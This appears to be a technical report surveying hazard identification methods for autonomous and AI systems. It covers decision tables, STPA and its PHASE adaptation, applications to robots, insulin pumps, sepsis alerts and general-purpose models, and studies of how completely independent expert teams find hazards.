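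The table marks stopping as a possible obstruction, even though it seems the safe choice for a robot. A stopped robot is a hazard if it waits in a fire exit, but not in a wide lobby. The surroundings also affect severity. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the same robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make a collision worse by lengthening the braking distance.

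The analysts turn each dangerous row into a hazardous scenario that combines an operating scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, the robot is following its planned path, a stationary object is ahead, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

This statement leaves out the robot's belief. The robot has noticed the object in the first row but not in the fifth, yet it hits the object at the same speed in both. A person standing there would be in the same danger either way. Hawkins and colleagues therefore treat belief as a hypothesised cause and exclude it from the hazard. Without the belief column, the 16 combinations reduce to eight, for the same reason that nine faults reduce to one lane departure.

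Leaving belief out also keeps the hazard valid for any design. Some learned models turn camera images directly into steering commands, and engineers may find nothing inside them that corresponds to "believes there is an object", but a robot using such a model could still drive into an object. The belief column still helps analysts choose a remedy. If the robot carried on despite believing there was an object, engineers need to change how it decides; otherwise, they need to improve its sensing or its interpretation of what it senses.

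### The insulin pump

The same reasoning applies to a system that doesn't move. An autonomous insulin pump monitors a patient's blood sugar and decides whether to increase, maintain, decrease or stop the infusion. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so the effect of each choice depends on which way the level is going. Hawkins and colleagues discuss cases in which the level rises, and the column for a falling level extends their reasoning:

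| Pump's choice | Blood sugar is rising | Blood sugar is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | Suitable if the dose is right | The level may become dangerously low |
| Maintain | The level may become dangerously high | The level may become too low |
| Decrease | The level may become dangerously high | Suitable if the dose is right |
| Stop | The level may become dangerously high | May help for a time, but the patient needs insulin again later |

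In one of the guidance's examples, the pump correctly registers that the patient's blood sugar has risen but maintains the infusion. If it had wrongly registered a steady level and maintained the infusion, the hazard would be the same, because the patient's blood sugar would still be rising without a response from the pump. The cause would be a bad decision in the first case and bad information in the second.

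Unlike the robot, the pump has no option that is safe in most situations. Stopping is dangerous when blood sugar is rising, so engineers can't have the pump switch off whenever it is uncertain. Doing nothing can also cause harm, and analysts would easily miss this if they looked only for wrong actions. The severity again depends on the surroundings. A patient with other health problems could die if no clinician noticed that the pump had reduced the dose.

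The table is too coarse to be the whole analysis. "Increase" covers both a suitable dose and ten times that amount, and the pump might make the right change an hour late. Analysts can find these cases by applying "more", "less" and "late" to each option.

### A trial with delivery robots

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, tried the decision table on small robots that carry packages around a three-storey university building. One of their scenarios combines a blind corner with a stationary object in the robot's path. They also count temporary blind corners, such as one created by a bag left against a desk.

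They used the decision table to find the dangerous choices, then ran a HAZOP only on the steps that could lead to those choices. This gave them 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the system that controls the building's doors, lift and lighting. For comparison, they ran Guiochet's form of HAZOP on every step. It produced 834 lines of analysis but no additional requirements for the robots.

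The result supports the claim that the decision table saves work, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting list of hazards is complete, because both analyses used the same task descriptions and the same model of the building. If these left out a type of person or object, both analyses probably missed the hazards it created. The researchers say that a complete domain model is essential. They tested only one kind of robot, in a building whose doors and lift they could control, and they don't claim that the result will hold elsewhere.

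### What black-box reasoning gains

A team can start as soon as it has agreed on the scenarios, before anyone has chosen a sensor or collected data. The results also remain valid if the design changes. If the UNICARagil engineers replaced a camera with radar, a car that speeds up towards a pedestrian would still be a hazard.

The method covers both faults and functional insufficiencies, such as a model mistaking a road sign for a vehicle, because it doesn't depend on why the behaviour occurs. Hawkins lists other sources of deviation that a search for broken parts could miss, including specification mistakes, misunderstandings between the car and people, and operation outside the intended domain.

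A deviation-based list also keeps the combined failures that the analysts of the road-works vehicle filtered out. It has a single entry for "the vehicle doesn't slow down for a person", however many things had to go wrong first. Graubohm and colleagues point out that some deviations may have no single malfunction behind them, so analysts would never find them by working from a list of malfunctions.

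### What it can miss

A scenario usually lasts seconds or minutes, so slow change is hard to see. Chambers (2025), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, argues that traditional methods such as HAZOP fail to capture risks specific to AI. One of these is concept drift, in which the world changes until what a model has learned no longer fits. A robot might brake two centimetres later each week because the scooters around it look less and less like those in its training data. After a year it would brake about a metre late, but no single week's behaviour would look like a deviation.

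The analysts would probably already have listed the hazard "the robot brakes too late for a scooter", but they would miss that it becomes more likely with time. They could add scenarios that last for months, or a guideword such as "increasingly late", and record in the hazard log that someone has to keep checking the braking distance. Chambers proposes adapting HAZOP and combining it with other established methods. The York guidance isn't enough on its own, because it covers only work done before the system enters service.

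Analysts also tend to consider one system at a time. A single robot that stops for an imaginary object blocks part of a corridor. If all the robots use the same model, a new poster on the wall could stop them all, and together they might block an exit during a fire. The York guidance doesn't explicitly cover groups of systems that work together. Osborne and colleagues left fleets of robots for later work, and Molloy and McDermid did the same with failures that have a common cause.

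A team can deal with this by drawing the system boundary around the whole fleet. The function then becomes "keep the corridors passable", and "more" prompts the analysts to ask what would happen if many robots stopped at once. The analysts still don't need to know anything about the model except that the robots share it. But the wider boundary adds the number and position of the robots to every scene, so the list grows quickly again.

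Some harms involve no visible movement. The six basic deviations would not include a car that slows down correctly with its brake lights off, or a delivery robot that drives perfectly while storing video of people in their offices. The usual reply is to define outward behaviour more broadly, so that it includes lights, messages, stored data and recommendations. For a system that reads cancer scans, the outward behaviour is a referral, and the deviation "no" identifies the hazard of failing to refer a patient. This works if the team has already thought of the harm, but a list of movements would not lead an analyst to think of privacy.

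A system can also behave safely despite misunderstanding its situation. One row in the delivery-robot study describes a robot that takes another route and so avoids a blind corner it hasn't detected. An observer would see nothing wrong, but the robot might drive round the next undetected corner at full speed. Osborne and colleagues label this outcome safe but based on an erroneous understanding. Missing this case does little harm to the preliminary list, since the same table includes the robot that doesn't detect the corner and drives on. Missing it matters more in testing, where engineers could count a lucky result as evidence of safety.

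The hardest problem arises when people disagree about what the system should do. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes HAZOP as based on the theory that deviations from the design or operating intention cause risk. If the intended behaviour is itself dangerous, looking for deviations will not reveal the hazard. Graubohm and colleagues assume that the desired behaviour in each scenario leads to no hazard. In their example, the desired behaviour is for the car to drive slowly past a pedestrian waiting in the middle of the road. Someone else might want the car to stop and let the pedestrian finish crossing, and would then count driving past as a deviation.

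The decision table reduces this problem because it requires an outcome for every option, including the one the designers prefer. A team that added "pass slowly" and "stop and wait" to a table for the pedestrian scenario would have to consider what happens if the pedestrian steps forward while the car is passing. The team could find a hazard in the intended behaviour without first agreeing on what the car should do.

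The team can't use the table to decide which risk to accept. Braking hard may save a pedestrian but injure a standing passenger, and letting the pedestrian cross may expose them to traffic in the other lane. Hawkins and colleagues leave such choices to separate ethical and legal work and take the resulting definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Until that definition exists, the team can enter both outcomes in the hazard log as candidates and record the disagreement alongside them.

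## How are hazards found when the system is treated as a control problem?

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts describe the whole service as a set of controllers, each of which gives instructions and gets information back. They then ask when an instruction, or the lack of one, would be dangerous. For a delivery robot service, the analysis includes the remote operator who helps when a robot gets stuck and the manager who decides how many robots one operator looks after, whereas a decision table for the robot covers only the robot's own choices.

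### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars halted a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as their designers intended and disabled the cars on board, and the ferries could not be unloaded until enough tow trucks arrived.

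Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods handle such events badly because analysts study each part of a system separately and then combine the results. This works for calculating an object's weight, but it fails when the parts affect each other indirectly. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to keep the parts and their interactions within safe limits.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides from MIT, presents control as a loop. A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a control algorithm and a process model, which is its current picture of the process. For a human controller, the process model is what the person believes.

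In Thomas's example, a computer disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft is on the ground. Something similar happened to the Mars Polar Lander. According to the handbook, the sensors produced false touchdown signals when the landing legs unfolded. This was normal sensor behaviour, but the software requirements omitted it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

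### From losses to unsafe control actions

Analysts begin by identifying losses, the outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent. These are usually death and injury, but they can include loss of privacy or reputation. The analysts then set the system boundary and make a short list of system-level hazards that could lead to each loss in unfavourable surroundings. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts the method to AI, recommends no more than ten losses and suggests starting with two to six hazards.

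The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. In a delivery service, the manager would be above the operators, who would be above the robots.

The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, an earlier set of slides, gives a form of requirement for each. The table applies them to an operator who can tell a stuck robot to drive on:

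| How the action is unsafe | Example | Form of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing it causes a hazard | The road is clear, but the operator leaves the robot standing in it | The controller must give the command when a stated condition holds |
| Providing it causes a hazard | The operator sends the robot on as a bus approaches | The controller must not give the command when a stated condition holds |
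| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The command arrives after the signal has changed | The controller must give the command within a stated time of an event |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator keeps the robot moving after it reaches a crowded pavement | The controller must stop giving the command within a stated time of an event |

A full statement of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because "drive on" is the right command when the road is clear.

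Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the operator might send the robot into the path of a bus because the video is two seconds old, or because the camera doesn't cover that side of the road.

### What a team can do before there is a model

STPA can start in early concept analysis because much of it needs very little design. Leveson and Thomas say traditional methods cannot start this early, but that contrast is too strong, since functional hazard assessment and the automotive method also start then.

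A team can name the losses and hazards as soon as it knows what the system is for. To draw the control structure, it has to know who or what will give commands to whom, but not how each controller will work. A box marked "alert system" can stand for a neural network, a simple formula or a nurse with a checklist. The team then derives the unsafe control actions from the arrows in the diagram.

One version of this third step does require a design, because analysts work through the variables that the controller's software uses to represent the process. Becker and colleagues had no such software when they studied automated lane centring, so they used "context variables" instead, such as whether the driver was paying attention. These variables describe the surroundings and the requests reaching the controller, so using them makes the step a black-box analysis.

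Loss scenarios depend much more on the design, because they involve particular sensors, connections and algorithms. Hawkins calls identifying them the most challenging part of STPA, since it relies heavily on engineering experience and has no systematic procedure. A learned controller makes this harder because its process model and control algorithm may be mixed together in millions of fitted numbers, so engineers can't read either one even after training. At the concept stage, a team can write only general scenarios, such as "the system gives no alarm because the training data contained few patients like this one".

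### A sepsis alert for preterm infants

One system that Rismani and colleagues analysed is an early warning system under development at a hospital in the Netherlands. It uses linear regression, a simple kind of learned model, to predict late-onset sepsis in preterm infants. Late-onset sepsis is a life-threatening illness that infants develop after the first week of life, from bacteria in their surroundings. At the time of the study, the model was running in the background without affecting anyone's care, so the researchers analysed how physicians would use it.

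Missing the disease can hurt an infant, and so can treating one who doesn't have it. The early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests may not show the disease until it is well advanced. Physicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, but these have harmful side effects.

The researchers listed five losses: life or health, time, reputation, privacy and quality. They identified three hazards in clinical use:

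- The physician misunderstands the model's output.
- The physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.
- The physician diagnoses sepsis too late.

The two hazards about diagnosis are system-level, because an observer could describe them without knowing that the hospital used a model. A misunderstanding hurts an infant only if it leads to a wrong or late decision, so it would fit better among the causes.

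The control structure contains three main control actions, for which the researchers found 12 unsafe control actions. In outline, they are:

| Control action | Not provided | Provided when it shouldn't be | Wrong time or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert system raises an alarm | No alarm although the risk is high | False alarm | Late alarm, or too many alarms |
| The physician orders a blood test | No test for an infant who needs one | Unnecessary test | Test too late or too early |
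| The physician diagnoses and prescribes | Sepsis goes untreated | Treatment based on a misreading | Treatment too late or too early |

An analyst could add that the physician stops the antibiotics too soon. The fourth type of unsafe action applies here because treatment continues over time, whereas ordering a test is a single act.

"Too many alarms" shows why the researchers included the physician in the system. One false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary test, but after many of them, the physician may start to ignore alarms, including one for an infant who has sepsis. A physician who relies on the system may also wrongly assume that the risk is low when there is no alarm. Rismani and colleagues point out that someone auditing only the model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss these problems.

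The hospital's policy also changes the diagram. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback and they remain at the top of the structure. If they have to act on it, the alert system moves above them and the alarm becomes a control action. A false alarm is then more likely to lead to treatment, even though the model is the same. Managers could decide whether physicians must act on the alarm before anyone collected data.

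### HAZOP and STPA on the same steering system

Becker and colleagues applied both HAZOP and STPA to a lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. For the HAZOP, they listed 24 functions, such as determining the car's position in the lane. They then used seven guidewords to imagine each function missing, too strong, too weak, cutting in and out, acting the wrong way, starting without a request, or stuck at one value. Some of the 168 combinations of function and guideword had more than one meaning. The analysts recorded 153 malfunctions and judged that 113 could lead to a hazard for the vehicle.

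For the STPA, they considered a single loss, a vehicle crash, and six control actions. The control module can steer, engage the system or disengage it. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off or take over the steering. The analysts expanded the four ways of being unsafe into nine columns, with separate ones for too much and too little steering, for example. The steering command had eight possible contexts, which gave 8 × 9 = 72 cells to consider. They then used a standard algorithm from logic to merge overlapping entries, leaving 11 unsafe control actions for steering and 48 in total. From these they went on to look for causes:

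| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 functions | 6 control actions |
| Dangerous deviations | 113 malfunctions | 48 unsafe control actions |
| Causes | Not part of this HAZOP | 1,005 causal factors |
| Vehicle-level hazards | 5 | 6 |

The 113 malfunctions are things the system does wrong, while the 1,005 causal factors from STPA are reasons for unsafe commands, so the two totals can't be used to conclude that STPA is nine times as thorough. Becker and colleagues used a third method, failure mode effects analysis, to look for causes of failed functions, and found 211 potential faults. Comparing this total with the STPA total is fairer but still uneven, because in the STPA they applied 26 prompts to every component and connection, so the same kind of cause, such as electromagnetic interference, could appear many times. Outside disturbances and harmful interactions with other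 parts of the vehicle account for 601 of the 1,005 causal factors.

The number of malfunctions also depends on how the analysts described the system. Hawkins notes that this HAZOP focused more on components than on the vehicle's behaviour. If the analysts had applied the same guidewords to the single function "keep the car in its lane", they would have had about seven deviations instead of 153.

The two methods produced nearly the same hazards. STPA added one, that neither the driver nor the car is steering, but after discussion the analysts decided that it belonged under "improper transition of control between the driver and the system", which both methods had identified. This left five hazards on the final list. The count of six before the merge doesn't measure what STPA can find by itself, because the analysts took their first list from engineering experience and published work and then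 refined it. The methods also weren't tried by independent teams.

STPA added a finding that the totals don't show. The analysts assumed that at the lower levels of automation the system would disengage when it detected an inattentive driver. HAZOP treats this as the correct function, so its guidewords lead to cases in which the system fails to disengage. In the STPA, the analysts asked when disengaging would be dangerous. One answer was when the driver isn't paying attention, because the system could then do what its designers wanted and still leave nobody steering.

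STPA also led the analysts to examine the driver's actions, which account for 21 of the 48 unsafe control actions. Neither method gives much information about learned perception in this case, because the study excluded perception errors, such as those due to poor lighting, unless faulty electronics caused them.

Leveson and Thomas, who helped to develop STPA, make the much stronger claim that in every evaluation it found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. The lane-centring study can't confirm this, because doing so would require controlled comparisons between separate teams.

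### Treating development as part of the system

A learned component gets much of its behaviour from decisions that people make months before anyone uses it. Rismani and colleagues therefore applied STPA to development as well as operation. Their adaptation is called PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, and they based it on three cases:

| Case | Kind of model | Human role in use |
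|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Linear regression | A physician makes the decision |
| Automatic insulin delivery | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards | The system sets the dose by itself |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image model | An artist uses the model as a tool |

Each case has three boundaries, drawn around stages such as data preparation, model development and use, with a control diagram for each. In the development diagrams, the controllers are mostly teams of people, and they control things such as datasets and models.

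For the sepsis alert, one hazard in data preparation is that the training data contain information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a special test. The model could learn to raise an alarm after such orders and score well on past cases. In use, it would then warn physicians about infants they were already worried about. A team that thought of this before collecting the data could exclude such information.

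In the text-to-image case, many unsafe control actions came from poor coordination. One team sets the requirements for filtering the training data, and another builds the product. If the first team is overloaded and delivers its requirements late, the second may use old filters and let harmful images into the data. The researchers found 47 unsafe control actions across the three stages of this case without needing detailed information about any particular model. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each stage.

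Drawing a boundary around one stage of development changes what counts as a hazard. Mislabelled training data are a hazard of the data-preparation process, but for the infant they are a possible cause of a late diagnosis. If analysts enter the mislabelled data and the late diagnosis in one hazard log without linking them, the log will mix dangers to patients with their causes. Linking them would let a reader trace a late diagnosis back to the team that could prevent it, which Rismani and colleagues regard as one of the method's main benefits.

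They found that the four steps carried over to AI with some changes. The losses had to include social harms, such as a loss of diversity in generated images. The same component could be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, as with the optional and compulsory alarms. They also added a kind of loss scenario in which the model's capabilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, an update or a new use.

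The control diagrams also showed where links were missing. In the insulin case, the pump's algorithm gets readings from a glucose sensor, but the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the algorithm or the pump. A patient who felt faint while the sensor was giving normal readings couldn't tell the system that something was wrong. The decision table for an insulin pump in the York guidance identifies the same dangers of too much and too little insulin, but it doesn't show who could notice them.

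These results are good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to quite different AI systems, but weaker evidence that analysts will find most of the hazards. The lead author did much of the work and checked it against published research and with experts, but no independent team repeated it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They also note that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people influence each other and make decisions together.

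### Models with no fixed function

A general-purpose model can answer medical questions, write software and draw pictures, so it has no fixed function or operating domain. Aviation analysts would have no definite list of functions to start from, and a HAZOP team would have no single intention to compare the behaviour with. STPA looks more suitable because it starts from losses, and people can name the outcomes they want to prevent without knowing every use of the model.

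Unsafe control actions are also difficult to identify, because whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. Analysts had to consider only eight contexts for the lane-centring system's steering command. A model's answer about a drug dose may help a nurse but endanger a parent who misreads the units, and nobody can list all the people who might ask or what they might do with the answer.

Rismani and colleagues encountered this problem with the text-to-image model. They concluded that a boundary around "use of the demo" would be too vague for analysts to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard, so they drew the boundary around an artist making and publishing a storyboard. The hazard that the video spreads false and harmful information could then be controlled through the artist's prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

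A hospital or a bank could do the same for its own use of a general-purpose model, since that use has a purpose, known users and an operating domain. The model's developer can't do this for every customer, but it can analyse its own control actions, such as releasing a version, changing a filter or withdrawing a version that proves dangerous. These actions are few enough to list, though the hazards identified will be less specific than those of a particular use.

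When a model acts through software tools, analysts can also limit the problem by examining the control actions those tools allow, whatever else the model can do. For example, if a hospital lets a general-purpose assistant cancel appointments, the assistant might fail to cancel when a patient asks, cancel an urgent appointment, or cancel before it has booked a replacement. The team would have to repeat the analysis whenever the assistant got a new tool. None of the three PHASE cases involved such an agent, so they don't show how well this would work in practice.

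*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues for applying STPA to the most capable models. Hazards can arise from interactions between a model and the people and software around it, so analysts can look for them even though the model's inner workings are poorly understood. The paper cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for complex software, but the service had a known purpose.

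The paper proposes STPA as a supplement to developers' existing safety measures and a check on what they cover. It also argues that without a systematic method, developers can't be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. STPA can't provide that confidence by itself, because it won't find unsafe control actions for a use that nobody included in the control structure. But naming the method would make a developer's work easier to check, because a reviewer who knew it was STPA could ask for the losses, the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions, and look for what was missing from each. A list of hazards from an internal workshop gives the reviewer much less to examine.

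## How many of the hazards do expert teams find?

Guidewords and control diagrams help analysts decide where to look for hazards, but experts often differ in which hazards they recognise. In three comparisons, two teams separately listed the hazards of the same system or process, and each team's first list contained only about a third to two-thirds of the other team's entries. The comparisons covered military equipment and hospital services, where the teams could draw on earlier projects or daily experience, whereas a team planning a new kind of robot would have less experience to use.

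### How a team works

A HAZOP team usually has a leader and five or six analysts from different disciplines, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on a London service for patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. For a delivery robot, the team might include an engineer, a remote operator and someone who knows how blind pedestrians use the pavement.

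One workshop used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT). Two facilitators went through a diagram of the clinic's tasks and asked what would happen if each one went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients. The other workshop used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each step could fail and scores their likelihood and severity. The SWIFT session took two hours and the FMEA session took six. Nine of the ten participants named lack of time as a limitation. It can also prevent an analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in children's hospital care, staff proposed 19 topics in six months but completed only eight assessments. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants had no time.

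Checklists and old hazard logs save time and help a team remember situations it might otherwise miss. Törner, Johannessen and Öhman (2006), in *Evaluation of Hazard Identification Methods in the Automotive Domain*, suggest that car makers reuse generic hazards for each type of component and keep a catalogue of the phases of a vehicle's use. For example, an electronic steering lock is obviously dangerous if it engages on a motorway, but a team might forget that a car being towed also has to steer. A catalogue that included towing would remind the team to consider that case.

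Teams often don't record their disagreements when they write up their results, so a later reader can't tell a unanimous score from a compromise. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a radiotherapy centre where staff individually scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. For half of the failures, the scores for severity, likelihood or detectability differed by more than five points. The team then met, agreed on a single set of scores, removed two failures and added four. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently and the team discussed any differences until everyone agreed, but nobody formally recorded them.

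Whole hazards can disappear in the same way. In one of the warfarin workshops, someone raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment. The group "parked" the point because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. It never reached the final list, although earlier safety work had identified it as a central problem. The group could have kept it in the hazard log as a candidate, with the name of the person who raised it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, go further and make doubts part of the argument. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", for example that the analysis left out certain hazards or that personal bias affected it. The developers then have to answer each defeater or accept less confidence in the claim.

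### Estimating what nobody found

A team can't prove that its list is complete because nobody has the full list to compare it with. If a last session produces nothing new, the team may have found every hazard, or it may have run out of ideas. The missing hazards belong to what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios, which by definition no one can count directly. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor sets a requirement that is easier to check. Analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A team could then state, for instance, that it had considered collisions but not battery fires.

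Analysts can estimate the number of missed hazards if two teams work independently. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40, or half. If team B is equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 30 hazards are half of the total, so there are 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards with m in common, the estimated total is

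N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves an estimated ten that neither team found. Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a 95 percent range for the total runs from about 50 to about 70.

The main assumption is that a hazard found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others, and engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same ones. If there were another 20 hazards that neither team could have thought of, the true total would be 80, but neither team's list would change and the estimate would still be 60.

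The estimate is also too low if the difficult hazards are merely unlikely to be found. For example, each team might have an 80 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 20 percent chance of finding each of 50 difficult ones. On average, each team finds 40 + 10 = 50 hazards, and both teams find the same 32 easy ones and two difficult ones. The estimate is then 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, which is more than a quarter below the true total of 100.

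Errors in matching can also make the estimate too high. If the two teams in the first example had worded five of their 20 shared hazards so differently that nobody recognised them as the same, m would fall to 15 and the estimated total would rise to 80.

### How far independent teams agree

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes two competing contractors hired by the UK Ministry of Defence to develop proposals for the same equipment, to be mounted on a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on the preliminary hazard list and related tasks (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the phase. A second auditor, who hadn't seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

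The table gives the results with those of two hospital studies. In the antibiotics study, two teams used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two drugs:

| What the teams analysed | Entries on each list | In common | Different entries in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment, midway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| Military equipment, end of phase | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |
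| Warfarin service | 61 and 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
| Antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |

Midway, the contractors had found an estimated 67 and 49 percent of the hazards on their equipment. Only one had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. By the end, the estimates had risen to between 85 and 88 percent. Caseley and colleagues think the lists had probably matured and that finding about 85 percent of hazards early in a project is realistic.

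That conclusion is probably too favourable for a preliminary list. The higher figure comes from the end of the phase, when each contractor had a technical solution to analyse. The estimated total also fell from 67.5 to 46.9, although the equipment probably did not have 20 fewer hazards. Some of the change may have occurred because contractors merged entries or the second auditor matched them more generously. For example, one contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other listed only "human error". An auditor could count that as three matches, one match or none.

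Matching affects the warfarin result even more. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first, so they added a category for partial matches and counted each as half. This gave an estimated total of 190, but it would have been about 150 if they had counted partial matches as full matches, and about 260 if they had ignored them. The teams also used different methods, and one spent three times as many hours, so differences between the people don't fully explain the disagreement. But in the antibiotics study, both teams used the same method and agreed no better.

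The teams also disagreed about serious hazards. The warfarin team that used FMEA gave 12 failures its highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. None had a full match on the other team's list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. Teams may also rate the same hazard differently. The two defence contractors assigned the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but for two others, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some differences had good reasons, such as one design using more toxic materials.

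These teams worked at a finer level than a preliminary analysis requires. The warfarin study lists "failure to document" and "incorrect documentation" separately, but both could lead to the same system-level hazard, that a patient takes the wrong dose. Teams that listed only system-level hazards would have fewer entries and would probably agree on more of them, but they could still miss the same subjects. Both warfarin teams worked from a diagram of the tasks under the service's own control, and both largely left out communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Capture-recapture couldn't have revealed this omission, because the two teams had the same diagram. Potts and colleagues conclude that the scope of an analysis considerably influences its results.

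### Checking lists against later events

A more direct test is to compare a team's list with what actually went wrong. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this for the antibiotics teams. They searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of these, or 59 percent. With so few incidents, the true proportion could be from about 40 to 75 percent.

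Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, and in the other two someone had prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug. Applying the guideword "no" to the function "give the drug" produces an omitted dose, so a systematic search through the functions should have found that failure. The teams had overlooked only two types of failure, but one was the most frequently reported of all, so the number of types missed is a poor measure of how much harm they could cause.

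In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank to test HAZOP and three other methods. Caseley and colleagues report that in Suokas's experiments, a HAZOP had identified 71 percent of the hazards in accident reports. They also report that in one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

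Both tests probably overstate the share of hazards that teams find. Staff don't report every incident, and some hazards cause no accident in the years covered, so a hazard that the team missed may be missing from the records too. The tests also can't be run until the system or something similar is in use, which is too late for the first list.

### Whether the method makes a difference

If teams disagree this much, a better method might help. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from a known hazard and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: the doors of a train, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft's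 collision warning system. The groups had two hours of training and two hours of work for each technique, and they produced lists of software safety requirements:

| Technique | Mean "recall" | Median share of requirement types found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.3 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.7 | 116 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than the other techniques. But STPA found nearly twice the share of the requirements that fault trees did in about a third more time, so it was also the most productive technique per minute.

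Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements each technique produced by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 1, so the total must count duplicates separately, unless no two techniques ever produced the same requirement. STPA's 44 percent is then its share of the combined output, not 44 percent of everything there was to find, and a longer list scores higher whether or not its entries are new. The better evidence for STPA is that its lists covered more types of requirement.

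The experiment also started at a later stage of development than preliminary hazard identification does. The students had design documents for each system, and fault tree analysis assumes that someone has already identified the hazard. The result supports using STPA to derive requirements, but it does not show which technique is best for producing the first list of hazards.

Sulaman and colleagues found a smaller difference when they applied FMEA and STPA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and then brakes. One researcher found 22 hazards with STPA. Another, who hadn't reviewed those results, then found 21 with FMEA. In their detailed comparison, 13 of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, leaving eight found only with FMEA and 11 found only with STPA. (Their summary diagram gives nine for STPA, apparently because it treats the 13 matches as one-to-one.) They concluded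 that the methods gave similar results, though STPA identified causes in more detail.

Each method had only one analyst, so we can't tell whether the 19 unmatched hazards are due to the methods or the analysts. Many of the entries are component failures, such as a missing brake signal. At the level of the whole vehicle, most of these would merge into "the car doesn't brake when it should" or "the car brakes when it shouldn't", which both analysts would have found.

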